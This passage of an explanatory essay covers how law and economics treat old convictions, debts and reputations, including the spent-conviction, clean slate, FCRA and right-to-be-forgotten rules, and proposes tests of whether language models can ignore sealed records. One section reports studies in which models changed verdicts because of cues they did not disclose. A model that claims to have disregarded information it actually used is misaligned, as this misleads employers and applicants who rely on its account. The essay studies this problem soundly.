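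LBC's *Kids who committed crimes like robbery or ABH won’t have to disclose* describes a 2026 consultation on ministers' proposals to change the disclosure rules for childhood convictions. People must now disclose some of these convictions for life when they apply for sensitive jobs. Under the proposals, a robbery conviction that didn't lead to custody would no longer need to be disclosed after five and a half years, but the record would remain. Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Records* (2026) reports that the minister Jake Richards acknowledged in June 2026 that the disclosure system can be complex for individuals and employers.

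The guidance has no separate rule for software, so an employer who lets a model use a spent conviction is presumably breaking the law just as one who reads it personally would be. Unlock, a charity that supports people with criminal records, has called for clear regulatory standards for criminal record data that AI generates or processes, according to Prisoners' Advice Service's *Report Explores the Right to Be Forgotten in the Digital Age* (2026). Unlock's *The Right to be Forgotten* adds that employers can easily find spent convictions online that an official check would not show.

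### Sealing in the United States

For a long time, Americans who wanted a conviction sealed or expunged usually had to ask a court. New York's procedure was hard to use and few people benefited, although more than two million people in the state have a conviction record (Grawert and Stroud, 2025, *New York’s Clean Slate Act*). An applicant might have to hire a lawyer, pay a fee and file a court petition.

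The legal scholars J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr used Michigan data to measure the effects of such a system in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020). Only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. Of those who did, 4.2% were convicted again within five years of the expungement. Their wages rose by more than 22% within a year, relative to their earlier trend. Most of the increase came from unemployed people finding jobs and people with very little work finding more or better work.

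The low rate of new convictions is good evidence that employers would have been wrong to treat people with expunged records as likely offenders, but it doesn't show that expungement prevents crime. Michigan required applicants to wait several years and then get a judge's approval, so those who succeeded were probably low-risk already. The wage figure has a similar weakness, because someone who applies to a court for expungement may also be looking harder for work that year.

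Under a "clean slate" law, the state seals eligible records automatically. Pennsylvania passed the first in 2018, Michigan passed one in 2020, and Missouri's in 2026 brought the total to fourteen states and Washington, D.C., according to Clean Slate Initiative's *State Campaigns*. The organisation, which campaigns for these laws, counts only those that cover arrests and misdemeanours and don't require an application. In *States of Clean Slate End of Year Wrap Up* (2025), it estimated that more than 18 million people were on a path to full or partial sealing at the end of 2025, though their records had not necessarily been sealed yet.

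Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* notes that most clean slate laws exclude certain serious offences, including sex crimes, child abuse and human trafficking. People whose records don't qualify for automatic sealing must still petition, and those with an eligible violent felony may have to wait five, seven or ten years before they can do so.

These differences affect what a sealed record reveals about someone. If it was sealed by petition, a judge may have looked at the person's conduct and approved, while automatic sealing may mean only that enough time passed and the offence was on the right list. A model that treated "sealed" as proof of good character would be right more often about the Michigan applicants than about people whose records were sealed automatically. It would also be misusing the status, because sealing is meant to keep employers from judging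 the conviction, favourably or unfavourably.

### Trying to ignore what one has read

The best protection for Dana is a background report that doesn't mention the theft. If the report includes "theft conviction, 2015, expunged", the model receives the information that expungement was meant to hide. An instruction to ignore the conviction doesn't remove it from the prompt. The model still processes the word "theft", and we can tell whether it made a difference only from the model's answers.

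Courts have the same problem when a jury hears something it shouldn't. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of inadmissible evidence, with 8,474 participants, and found that the evidence had a small but reliable effect on verdicts even after the judge told jurors to ignore it. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes their finding that instructions worked less well against prosecution evidence when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. It lists possible causes, including resistance to being told what not to do and the difficulty of legal language. A model probably has nothing like this resistance, but it could well misread an unclear instruction.

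Many people expect judges to be better than jurors at ignoring inadmissible information. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this with real judges and invented cases. In one case, a consultant sued a film studio, claiming that over breakfast its owner had promised him a producer's credit. Of the 45 judges given no further information, 25 (55.6%) found for the consultant.

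Thirty-six other judges first had to decide whether the studio could use a recording in which the consultant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of these, 24 ruled it inadmissible because it was a confidential conversation between lawyer and client. Only seven of those 24 (29.2%) then found for the consultant. The 12 judges who allowed the recording found for him at nearly the same rate, 25%, so excluding it made no detectable difference.

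The 24 judges had chosen their own ruling, so they might have differed from the comparison group in other ways. But that would explain the gap only if the judges who sided with the studio over the recording were also the most inclined to favour the consultant, which seems unlikely. A stronger reason for caution is that the recording was close to decisive. An old theft is much weaker evidence of whether Dana would be a good bookkeeper, so it should be easier to set aside.

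Judges in other experiments also had difficulty ignoring a plaintiff's criminal convictions, which is closer to Dana's case. But they were able to ignore what a search had found when they decided whether the police had good enough grounds for it. They also ignored information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer.

Wistrich and colleagues distinguish rules that exclude misleading evidence to make verdicts more accurate from rules that exclude useful evidence to serve another policy. Sealing and the protection of lawyers' conversations are both policy rules. A sealed theft conviction may still have a little predictive value, but the law seals it to give people a new start. An employer who tells a model that the conviction is irrelevant is therefore giving the wrong reason for disregarding it. "The law does not allow us to use this" would be more accurate,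 though nobody appears to have tested which wording works better with models.

Experiments on models have mostly used other kinds of forbidden information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) in which models graded material after seeing scores from an earlier assessment. The models' scores moved towards the earlier ones, and an instruction to disregard those scores didn't remove the effect. In a study by Liu and Gao (2026), models checking computer code found fewer faults after receiving false assurances about it, and instructions didn't reliably restore their performance. But Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models often ignored a wrong reference answer. Whether a model can disregard information seems to depend on the task and on how the information appears.

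An earlier score and a conviction are both somebody else's verdict, but only the score is a direct answer to the question the model has to answer, so the size of the effect could be quite different for Dana.

An instruction to ignore information can also do more than cancel its effect. When Mallari's team told Llama to ignore protected characteristics, for example, its forecasts became much more lenient. A model told to ignore a sealed conviction might likewise treat the person more leniently than someone with no record.

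A court order may have less effect if it is mentioned late in a conversation. Wu found that simulated jurors' early impressions tended to persist. If a recruiter asks for a first opinion of Dana and mentions the court order afterwards, the model reads its earlier answer again when it reconsiders. That answer is likely to influence the new one, but Wu didn't test an instruction to disregard evidence.

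An employer also cannot rely on the model's own account of what it ignored. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that had to choose between two answers, and added cues such as an answer's source or date. It reports that the models often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cues. The effect was larger for creative writing than for factual explanations, and cues about ethnicity made almost no difference. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old. Still, a sentence such as "I have disregarded the sealed conviction" is weak evidence that a model did so.

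No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing an expunged, sealed or spent conviction affects a model's decision. Such an experiment would be easier with models than with judges. Wistrich and colleagues needed different judges for each version of a case, because a judge who has heard a recording cannot forget it at will. A researcher can give one model the same file with and without the conviction, in separate conversations, as often as needed.

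### Dana's file in four versions

A test of this kind could have the model score Dana's suitability from 0 to 100 on each of four versions of her application. The scores below are invented.

| Version | What the prompt adds | What a consistent model should do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | A harmless sentence of similar length | Judge her on her skills and experience | 72 |
| No status | "Convicted in 2015 of stealing from an employer in March 2014" | Weigh the theft, allow for its age, and point out that its legal status is unknown | 54 |
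| Sealed | The same line, plus "A court has sealed this conviction" | Give the theft no weight where the law forbids its use, and point out that it should not be in the file | 61 |
| Sealed, with instruction | The same again, plus "Do not consider this conviction" | Give the theft no weight | 67 |

Leakage is the difference in Dana's score between the version with no record and the sealed version with the instruction. The theft lowers Dana's score by 18 points when the file doesn't give the record's status. Marking the record "sealed" restores seven of those points and adding the instruction restores another six, so the leakage is five points, more than a quarter of the original penalty.

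Comparing only the two sealed versions would be misleading, because the instruction raises the score from 61 to 67 and an employer might conclude that the problem is solved. If the score rose to 75 instead, Dana would be better off than an applicant with no record. The conviction would then have affected the decision in her favour, so a fair test has to look for differences in both directions.

Without the instruction, the right result for the sealed version depends on the law. Sealing may bind the agencies that hold the record without placing the same duty on every private employer. Researchers should state the applicable rule in the prompt, or they will mistake a model's ignorance of the statute for a failure to disregard the theft. The version without a status also needs careful wording. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* had models check whether documents were still current, using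 records with missing links. In one condition, the record truthfully said only that no replacement was recorded, but the models still caught fewer outdated documents. "No sealing order recorded" might similarly lead a model to assume that it can use Dana's conviction, even if an order was issued but never reached the database.

A fifth version, which contains no conviction but still tells the model not to consider sealed convictions, would help to explain any leakage. If Dana's score fell, the instruction itself would be acting as a hint that she had something to hide. An employer could reduce that risk by putting the same general instruction in every applicant's prompt, so that it doesn't single anyone out.

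As with the waiting times for reoffending, the whole margin of error should fall within a limit set in advance, perhaps one point of leakage. The researcher should also repeat the versions with a theft from two years ago. If the leakage were eight points for the recent theft and three for the old one, the model would still be weighing the offence by its age when it should be giving it no weight.

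The model's written output needs to be checked separately from its score. A model could give Dana the same score she would have received without a record and then add, "This does not take into account her sealed theft conviction." The score would show no leakage, but the recruiter would know about the theft.

Even the version with no record may contain traces of the conviction. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from applications. The models' relative treatment of different groups changed little, and a statistical program could still predict race and gender from what remained. If Dana went to prison, her work history might have an unexplained gap in 2015. Instructing the model won't remove such traces, so the system would have to be designed to remove them before the model reads the file.

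### Proof that someone has changed

A sealed or spent conviction should stop counting whether or not the person can prove they have reformed. Proof of reform matters when an employer may still consider the conviction. Under the UK guidance, employers should then look at the person's conduct before and since the offence, along with its nature, how long ago it happened, its relevance to the job, the person's age at the time and whether it was part of a pattern.

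Steady work is the easiest evidence for a model to find because it is in the résumé, but it also partly reflects what other employers decided. Someone who was turned down for forty jobs has no work history to show, but may have changed just as much as Dana. A missing work history is therefore weaker evidence against a person than a good one is in her favour.

Treatment is useful evidence of reform if it dealt with a cause of the offence. A course for problem gambling would be relevant if Dana had stolen to pay gambling debts, but not if she had stolen because she was behind on her rent. Citing the course would also require her to disclose something about her health.

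A reference can be more specific. A charity treasurer who has watched Dana handle cash for ten years can give details that a general letter about her good character lacks. Software can now write either kind of letter, so the employer should be able to contact the person who signed it.

A certificate of rehabilitation comes from a court or public agency and confirms that the holder has met certain conditions. Peter Leasure and Tia Stevens Andersen tested Ohio's version in *The Effectiveness of Certificates of Relief as Collateral Consequence Relief Mechanisms* (2016). They applied for jobs as invented people, some of whom had a one-year-old felony drug conviction. Applicants with a certificate were more than twice as likely to receive an interview invitation or job offer as those with the same conviction and no certificate, and did nearly as well as applicants without a record.

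The result doesn't necessarily mean that employers believed the applicants had changed. Ohio's certificate also gives an employer some legal protection if someone later sues over the hire. In *Breaking Down Barriers* (2018), a study for RAND, Hunt, Smart and colleagues asked employers what would make them more willing to consider an applicant with a record. A certificate confirming good past performance at work made employers 53% more likely to consider the applicant. A promise to supply a replacement if the person proved unsuitable made them 69% more likely, although it isn't evidence of the applicant's character. The choices were hypothetical, and real hiring might differ.

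No comparable experiment with language models seems to exist. The kidney study came closest, but it didn't vary the strength of the evidence that the patients had stopped their harmful behaviour.

A good reference helps any applicant, so testing whether a model treats one as evidence of reform requires comparing its effect on applicants with and without a conviction. Suppose a model scores an applicant with no record at 70 without a reference and 76 with one. It scores an otherwise identical applicant with an old, unsealed theft conviction at 50 without the reference and 62 with it. The reference adds six points for the first applicant and twelve for the second, and only the extra six suggest that the model treats it as evidence of reform. A certificate of rehabilitation is harder to test this way, because an applicant with no conviction couldn't have one.

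For Dana, a certificate could even defeat the purpose of sealing, because it reveals to the employer that she was convicted. The treasurer's reference avoids this problem if it doesn't mention the theft. It could also expose leakage that the scores alone might hide. A researcher could add the reference to the file with no record and to the sealed file with the instruction. If it raised her score by four points in the first case and nine in the second, the model would probably be using the reference to offset the theft, despite the instruction not to consider the theft.

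## Time-limited and permanent reputations

Sealing and spent-conviction rules deal with criminal records. In the United States, a separate law limits how long companies may report other negative information about a person, such as an unpaid debt, a lawsuit or an arrest. Each item can appear in full until a fixed date and must then be removed, which makes much of a credit or background report a time-limited reputation. Economists have studied how lenders and borrowers behave when old records disappear, and computer scientists have designed scores in which old reports fade gradually.

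### Seven years, ten years or no limit

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs consumer reporting agencies, mainly credit bureaus and background-check companies, which collect information about people and sell it to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. One section of the Act, titled *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* in the U.S. Code, forbids these agencies to include certain items in a report after a set time.

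| Item | Federal limit | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | The court's order for relief or adjudication |
| Arrest, civil suit or civil judgment | 7 years, or until the statute of limitations expires if that is later | Date of entry |
| Debt sent to collection or written off | 7 years | 180 days after the missed payments began |
| Most other adverse items | 7 years | Date of the item |
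| Criminal conviction | None | Does not apply |

Suppose a man went bankrupt in March 2017, then stopped paying a new credit card in January 2019. The 180 days for the card debt ended around the end of June 2019, so agencies could report it until about the end of June 2026. A report in December 2026 may include the bankruptcy but not the card debt. If the bank sold the debt to a collector in 2022, that did not restart the period.

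Congress originally set a seven-year limit for convictions too, but removed it in 1998. Some states, including California, have their own limits. Under the federal Act alone, a correct report omits Dana's 2015 conviction only because a court sealed it. Without the sealing, an agency could report it for the rest of her life. If prosecutors had dropped the case instead, an agency would normally have had to remove the arrest from her report by 2022.

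The time limits don't apply to reports for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job with an expected salary of at least $75,000. Congress set these amounts in 1996 and did not link them to inflation, so the salary exception now covers many more jobs. An old debt that was missing from Dana's report for a bookkeeping job could reappear if she applied to be a finance manager.

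That is possible because the Act limits what an agency may report but not what it may keep. The limits also don't stop an employer from finding an old bankruptcy in a newspaper archive, or a language model from learning about it in training. But when the agency follows the rule, it leaves the old item out of the report, so a model given the report doesn't have to calculate whether the item is too old.

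### The EEOC's factors

The main federal advice on how employers should weigh the time since a conviction came from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy excludes one racial group more than others and the employer can't show that the policy is related to the job and necessary for the business. A ban on applicants with convictions can have this effect because arrest and imprisonment rates differ between racial groups.

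The EEOC's 2012 guidance recommended that employers consider at least three factors, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) explains:

- the nature and gravity of the offence
- the time since the offence or the end of the sentence
- the nature of the job.

It also encouraged employers to let a rejected applicant offer evidence such as references or a good work history. Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds 2012 Criminal Records Guidance* (2026) traces the approach to a 1975 appeal court ruling against a railroad that refused to hire anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence.

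The guidance did not set a number of years, so two employers could both consider the age of Dana's theft and disagree about whether twelve years was long enough. They could also start counting from different dates.

The EEOC voted on 28 October 2026 to rescind this guidance with immediate effect, and announced the decision the next day. Employers don't have to abandon lawful practices that they adopted because of it. Title VII has not changed, and Duane Morris notes that applicants can still sue over disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance*, employers will probably argue in such cases that the rescission weakens the claim. State and local laws on hiring people with criminal records also remain, and some require an individual review.

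Federal enforcement had weakened before the vote. According to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*, the EEOC instructed its offices in an internal memo in September 2025 to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. This matters especially for screening software because, according to Bradford Kelley, a lawyer who once advised a Republican commissioner at the agency, discrimination by AI systems is more likely to involve disparate impact than intent.

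In June 2026, the Justice Department went further, describing background checks as "presumptively job-related" in an opinion. On that view, only an irrational or arbitrary practice could create liability for disparate impact. Fisher Phillips' *DOJ Says EEOC Guidance on Unintentional Bias Is Unconstitutional* points out that the opinion guides federal agencies, but the courts will decide whether it is correct.

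An employer can still write the three factors into a model's system prompt, and the reoffending data are a good reason to include elapsed time. But an employer that leaves the age of a conviction out of the prompt now faces less risk of federal enforcement than it would have in 2012.

### Whether an AI-made profile is a report

It is unclear whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the scores and profiles that AI companies produce about applicants. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* also relies on California law. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and that employers often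 discarded low-ranked applicants before anyone read their applications. The plaintiffs say they were entitled to know about these reports and dispute mistakes in them.

They also allege that Eightfold collects data from social media profiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). An Eightfold spokesperson denied this and said the company uses only information from candidates and its employer customers, Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*.

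The answer depends on two definitions in the Act, which the FTC publishes as *Fair Credit Reporting Act*. A consumer report is information from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, which a business uses or expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. A score for likely success in a job fits the part about employment decisions well. It is harder to establish that the score comes from a consumer reporting agency. To qualify as one, the company must regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to third parties.

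Eightfold argued in its motion to dismiss that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' own information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports Eightfold by comparing its product to database software, whose seller doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it. The comparison is imperfect because a database doesn't normally produce a judgment about the people in it, and it would fail if the applicants proved that Eightfold added outside information to their profiles.

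In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that algorithmic scores used in hiring were likely to be consumer reports. Jacobs notes that the Trump administration later rescinded the guidance. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the Eightfold case is now in federal court in California. The last filing on the motion to dismiss was on 9 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*. The court had not ruled by early October.

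Even if the applicants win, the ruling might not settle how the time limits apply to scores. Suppose a company's software lowers an applicant's score from 4 to 3 because of a nine-year-old lawsuit over unpaid rent, and the employer sees only the 3. The Act forbids a report "containing" the expired lawsuit. Whether the score contains the lawsuit that lowered it is debatable, and the court may never need to decide, because the main claims concern notice, consent and correction. An employer that runs its own language model on applications is even less likely to fall under the Act's rules for agencies, since it isn't supplying a report to anyone else.

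### What happens when a bankruptcy disappears

Bankruptcies allow a fairly direct test of a fixed time limit, because the record disappears on a known date while the borrower has not changed. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), the economist David Musto studied people whose bankruptcies left their credit reports after ten years. Their credit scores rose, and they obtained more bank cards with higher total credit limits. The effect was strongest for people who were otherwise better credit risks, presumably because their reports contained little else that lowered their scores.

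The improvement didn't last, and these people eventually had lower scores and missed more payments than their original scores, which took the bankruptcy into account, predicted. Musto calls the removal market efficiency in reverse, because lenders had already priced in a useful fact and then had to act as if they didn't know it.

Hiding a useful record from lenders would explain why they became too optimistic, but not why borrowers did worse than scores based on full information had predicted. The extra credit itself may have caused trouble, since a person with five cards can run up more debt than a person with one. If so, removing the record helped some people borrow and later harmed some of them.

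The result depends on lenders relying on the report and having no easy substitute. A lender whose software searched old court notices could find the bankruptcy anyway, and the jump in credit would presumably be smaller. The result also doesn't fully apply to Dana's case. The New York figures suggest that very little excess risk remains ten years after a property offence, whereas knowing about a ten-year-old bankruptcy still seemed to help lenders. A job may also make a person less likely to offend, but a new credit card doesn't help a person repay old debt.

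### When forgetting a default can help

Musto measured what happened after the record of a default was removed. A full assessment must also consider how borrowers behave beforehand, when they know the record will eventually be removed. Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi modelled both effects mathematically in *Bankruptcy: Is It Enough to Forgive or Must We Also Forget?* (2015). In their title, "forgive" means cancelling a debt and "forget" means hiding the record of the default from future lenders.

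In the model, entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly to pay for risky projects. Some entrepreneurs are riskier than others, and a risky one can improve the odds of success by working harder. Lenders can't observe risk or effort, so they judge entrepreneurs by their past defaults.

An invented example shows the main trade-off. A lender offers loans of 100, gets nothing back from a failed project, and charges just enough to break even. An entrepreneur with a known default repays 70% of the time, so the lender would have to charge her about 143. Her project earns only 130 if it succeeds, so nobody lends to her. If the law hides her default, the lender can't tell her apart from nine other borrowers who each repay 95% of the time. The group's average repayment rate is 92.5%, so she gets a loan, and all ten borrowers owe about 108. The other nine would have owed about 105 if her default were visible.

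She now has access to credit that she could lose by defaulting again, so she has a reason to work harder. If working harder raises her chance of repaying to 90%, the lender needs to charge only about 106, and forgetting costs the other borrowers very little.

Forgetting also weakens the penalty for default, so some borrowers may take less care to avoid it. In Elul and Gottardi's model, some forgetting is still best if borrowers care enough about their future access to credit and careless projects don't lose too much money. Borrowers who think only about the present won't work harder to protect their future credit. If careless projects lose a great deal, the losses from lending to people who remain careless outweigh the gain.

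The law has to require lenders to forget old defaults, because no lender would choose to do so alone. In the example, a lender who kept the old records could offer the other nine borrowers 105 and leave the entrepreneur who had defaulted to its competitors. Employers would face a similar problem if they promised one another not to look at old thefts. Even where a law exists, a search tool or a model's training data could recreate the problem by giving some lenders or employers information that the others no longer have.

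The model assumes that a second chance changes people's behaviour, but it can't show how often this happens. Musto's borrowers did worse than predicted once their records had gone, which is a reason for doubt. But his study doesn't include the people who might have borrowed more carefully at an earlier stage, or measure what the extra credit was worth to those who repaid it.

### Behaving well until the record is clean

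A time limit can also encourage people to wait until it expires. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz modeled a seller who deals with a series of customers, each of whom sees only the seller's most recent actions. Some sellers are always honest, while opportunists cheat when it is profitable.

An opportunistic seller who has just cheated behaves well while the cheating is still on record, because customers will trust a clean record more. Once the record is clean, the seller looks honest and can profit from that trust by cheating again. Customers may understand this and still buy from a seller who cheated recently, because they expect honest treatment until the record is clean. Liu and Skrzypacz call the growing trust a reputation bubble.

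Suppose customers can see a seller's last seven sales. A seller who cheats after every seven honest sales will cheat one customer in eight, each time just after the previous case has disappeared from the record. A permanent record would expose the seller as an opportunist for good after one visible act of cheating. But a seller whom nobody will ever trust again has no reputation to protect, and so has one less reason to behave well.

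The pattern assumes that cheating is more profitable when trust is high, that customers can't discover older actions elsewhere, and that the seller plans ahead. These assumptions fit a dishonest trader on an online marketplace better than most people with a conviction. A thief can't count on the police overlooking the next theft. RAND also estimates that about three-quarters of people with a first conviction have no second within ten years, which doesn't suggest that many are waiting for their record to expire before offending again.

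### A score that fades

An online marketplace doesn't have to choose between showing a bad report in full and deleting it. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), the computer scientists Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a score that combines good and bad reports:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good reports and s the number of bad ones. The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting everyone with one good and one bad report. A newcomer therefore scores 1/2, and one bad report lowers the score to 1/3. The score is an estimate of the chance that the next transaction will go well.

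To make old reports fade, the system multiplies r and s by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 after each period, then adds any new reports. A factor of 1 keeps all reports at full weight permanently, and a factor of 0 keeps only those from the latest period. With a factor of 0.8, a single bad report counts as 0.8 after one period, 0.64 after two, and about 0.107 after ten. If there have been no other reports by then, the score is 1 / 2.107, or about 0.475.

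The table compares this score with a permanent one and with an invented rule that deletes the report after seven periods.

| Periods since the bad report | Permanent memory | Factor of 0.8 | Deleted at seven periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.430 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.333 | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

The report's weight halves every 3.1 periods, but the score takes about 4.1 periods to recover half of what it lost. A designer who wants a particular half-life must therefore decide whether it applies to the report or to the score. In New York, the extra risk after a property offence halved about every 2.4 years. The report's weight would fall at the same rate if the factor were about 0.75 a year. For violent offences, where the extra risk had a half-life of 3.5 years, the factor would be about 0.82.

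Good reports fade at the same rate as bad ones, which can be unfair to people with long records. With a factor of 0.8, someone who receives one good report every period can never score above about 0.86, because older reports fade as new ones arrive, so twenty years of honest behavior score almost the same as ten.

Looking at a single person's score in isolation is also misleading. Suppose someone gets one bad report and then one good report in each of the next ten periods. The score is 0.846 with permanent memory and slightly lower, at 0.831, with the forgetting factor. Without the bad report, the scores would have been 0.917 and 0.845. The bad report therefore lowers the score by 0.071 with permanent memory but by only 0.014 with forgetting, and this reduction is what matters when an employer compares applicants.

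The formula would be a poor way to judge Dana. It suits a marketplace where customers report on most sales, good or bad. Courts record thefts, but nobody records the days when a bookkeeper doesn't steal. If a screening tool counted her conviction as a bad report and had no others, it would estimate a one-in-three chance that her next transaction would be honest, which is absurdly low. A sensible system would start from the low rate of theft among all employees and adjust for the conviction and its age.

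### Comparing a cliff, gradual decay and permanence

A cliff is a step curve that drops to zero. Gradual decay is the most accurate curve for forecasting behaviour, because the risk of reoffending also declines gradually. With the 2.4-year half-life as a rough guide, about 13% of the extra risk after a property offence remains at seven years. An employer using a seven-year cliff would treat the record as if all the original extra risk remained until that date, and as if none did afterwards. The cliff that best fits the falling risk comes after one half-life, or 2.4 years. A later date makes sense only if the employer considers hiring a thief a worse mistake than rejecting someone who would have been honest. Permanence is the least accurate for old offences, and its error grows every year.

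How much more a permanent record deters people than a time-limited one depends on how much weight they give to future losses. Suppose a record harms someone equally every year, and she treats a loss next year as 80% as bad as the same loss now. The first seven years then account for 79% of the total harm of a permanent record as she weighs it, so a seven-year limit would preserve most of the deterrent. For someone who treats next year's loss as 95% as bad, those years account for only 30%. After a first offence, a time limit gives people a reason to stay out of trouble that a permanent record does not, because they can look forward to losing the bad record.

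A cliff gives people the clearest fresh start because they know when it will come. Gradual decay may not give them one, even when the old report carries almost no weight. In the table, someone with an old bad report still scores 0.497 after twenty periods, so a tool that ranks applicants would place that person below everyone with a score of 0.5. This difference has almost no predictive value, but it could decide who gets an interview.

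A cliff is also the easiest rule to exploit by timing. An opportunist can wait for the date, and a dishonest debt collector can report a false starting date to keep a debt visible for longer. Gradual decay makes waiting for a particular day less useful, but people can still dilute a bad report with easily obtained good ones. Five fake reviews would raise the score of a marketplace seller with one bad report from 0.33 to 0.75. Permanence rewards people who can change their identity, since the same seller could open a new account and start at 0.5. Decay reduces the incentive to switch, because after ten periods a new account would add only about 0.025 to the score. Dana can't open a new account, so a permanent record would affect her more than a dishonest seller.

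Employers that set a minimum score can unintentionally turn gradual decay into a fixed waiting period. If an employer interviewed only people who scored at least 0.45, someone with one bad report would fail after six periods, with a score of 0.442, and pass after seven, with 0.453. The formula doesn't specify this seven-period wait, and raising the minimum to 0.48 would extend it to twelve.

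## The right to be forgotten and what a model retains

European law, unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can apply to newspaper archives and search engines. Under the right to be forgotten, people can ask a search engine, a publisher or an AI company to remove certain information about them, even if it is true. The right has no fixed waiting period, so courts weigh the age of the information against the public's remaining interest in it.

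### From an auction notice to Article 17

In 1998, a newspaper published two notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's home, and in 2009 he first asked it to remove them (inimoigustegiid.ee, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*). The auction was to recover social security debts, a matter he had settled long before he complained to Spain's data protection authority in 2010 that a Google search for his name still led to the notices (Serdaroglu, 2025, *From Search Engines to Large Language Models*). The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google.

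Google appealed, which led to the European Court of Justice's May 2014 judgment in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales*. The court reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a structured profile of that person, assembled from pages that would otherwise be hard to connect. Google decides how and why to assemble these profiles, so it has legal duties separate from the newspaper's.

The court also held that showing accurate, lawfully published information can become unlawful once the information is no longer relevant, given the time that has passed. González did not have to prove that the links harmed him. As a rule, his rights outweighed both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the notices by searching his name. The result could be different for someone with a role in public life.

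The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, sets out the right to be forgotten in Article 17. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, historical and scientific research, statistics, and archiving in the public interest. Article 16 gives people a separate right to have inaccurate information about them corrected.

### Two businessmen and a doctor

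In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), two businessmen wanted Google to delist reports of their old convictions, and the English High Court ruled for one and against the other. Both convictions were spent, so a spent conviction does not guarantee delisting. The judge kept both men anonymous so that the case would not publicise what they wanted people to forget.

NT1 had committed a dishonest business offence and was still in business. He had not accepted his guilt or shown remorse, and he had misled the public and the court. The judge thought the links still helped protect people from being misled again. NT2 had pleaded guilty to an offence that did not involve dishonesty, had expressed genuine remorse and now worked in a different field. The judge saw no evidence that he would reoffend and no need to warn anyone about him.

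Remorse clearly counted, but the two men differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from the judgment how much. It seems to have mattered partly as evidence of what each man would do next. A wrongly convicted person who maintained his innocence would resemble NT1 in showing no remorse, but not in the other respects.

The length of NT1's sentence also counted against him. When he received four years in prison, he had no reason to expect that the conviction would ever become spent. A later change in the law made that possible, but in 2018 a slightly longer sentence would still have prevented it. Parliament has since relaxed that rule too, so the length of his sentence would probably count less against him today.

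*Hurbain v Belgium* concerned the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir*'s own archive. In 1994 the newspaper reported on a road accident that killed two people and injured three, and named the driver, a doctor (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*). A court convicted him in 2000, and he obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006 after serving his sentence. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online for free, and the article came up immediately in a search for his name. The Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the doctor's name with an X. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the order by twelve votes to five.

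The court set out seven factors for such cases:

- the nature of the information
- the time since the events and since publication, in print and online
- whether the information is still of interest
- whether the person is well known, and their conduct since
- the harm caused by keeping it online
- how easily people can find it
- the effect on press freedom.

Twenty years had passed since the accident by the time of the Belgian appeal judgment. The article's only remaining value to the debate about road safety was statistical, and the driver's name added nothing to that. He was not a public figure, but because he was a doctor, patients and colleagues might look him up. His rehabilitation helped his case, though the court said it would not have been enough alone. Unlike González, he also had to show serious harm, because changing an archive interferes with the press more than removing a search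 result does.

| | González | NT1 | NT2 | The doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past matter | Auction over unpaid debts | False accounting conspiracy; four years in prison | Surveillance conspiracy; six months in prison | Fatal road accident |
| Age | 11 years at his first request | Many years; conviction spent | Many years; conviction spent | 16 years at his first request |
| Public role | None that justified the links | Limited, but still in business | Now in a different field | None |
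| Accuracy | Accurate | No material error found | One article misleading | Accurate |
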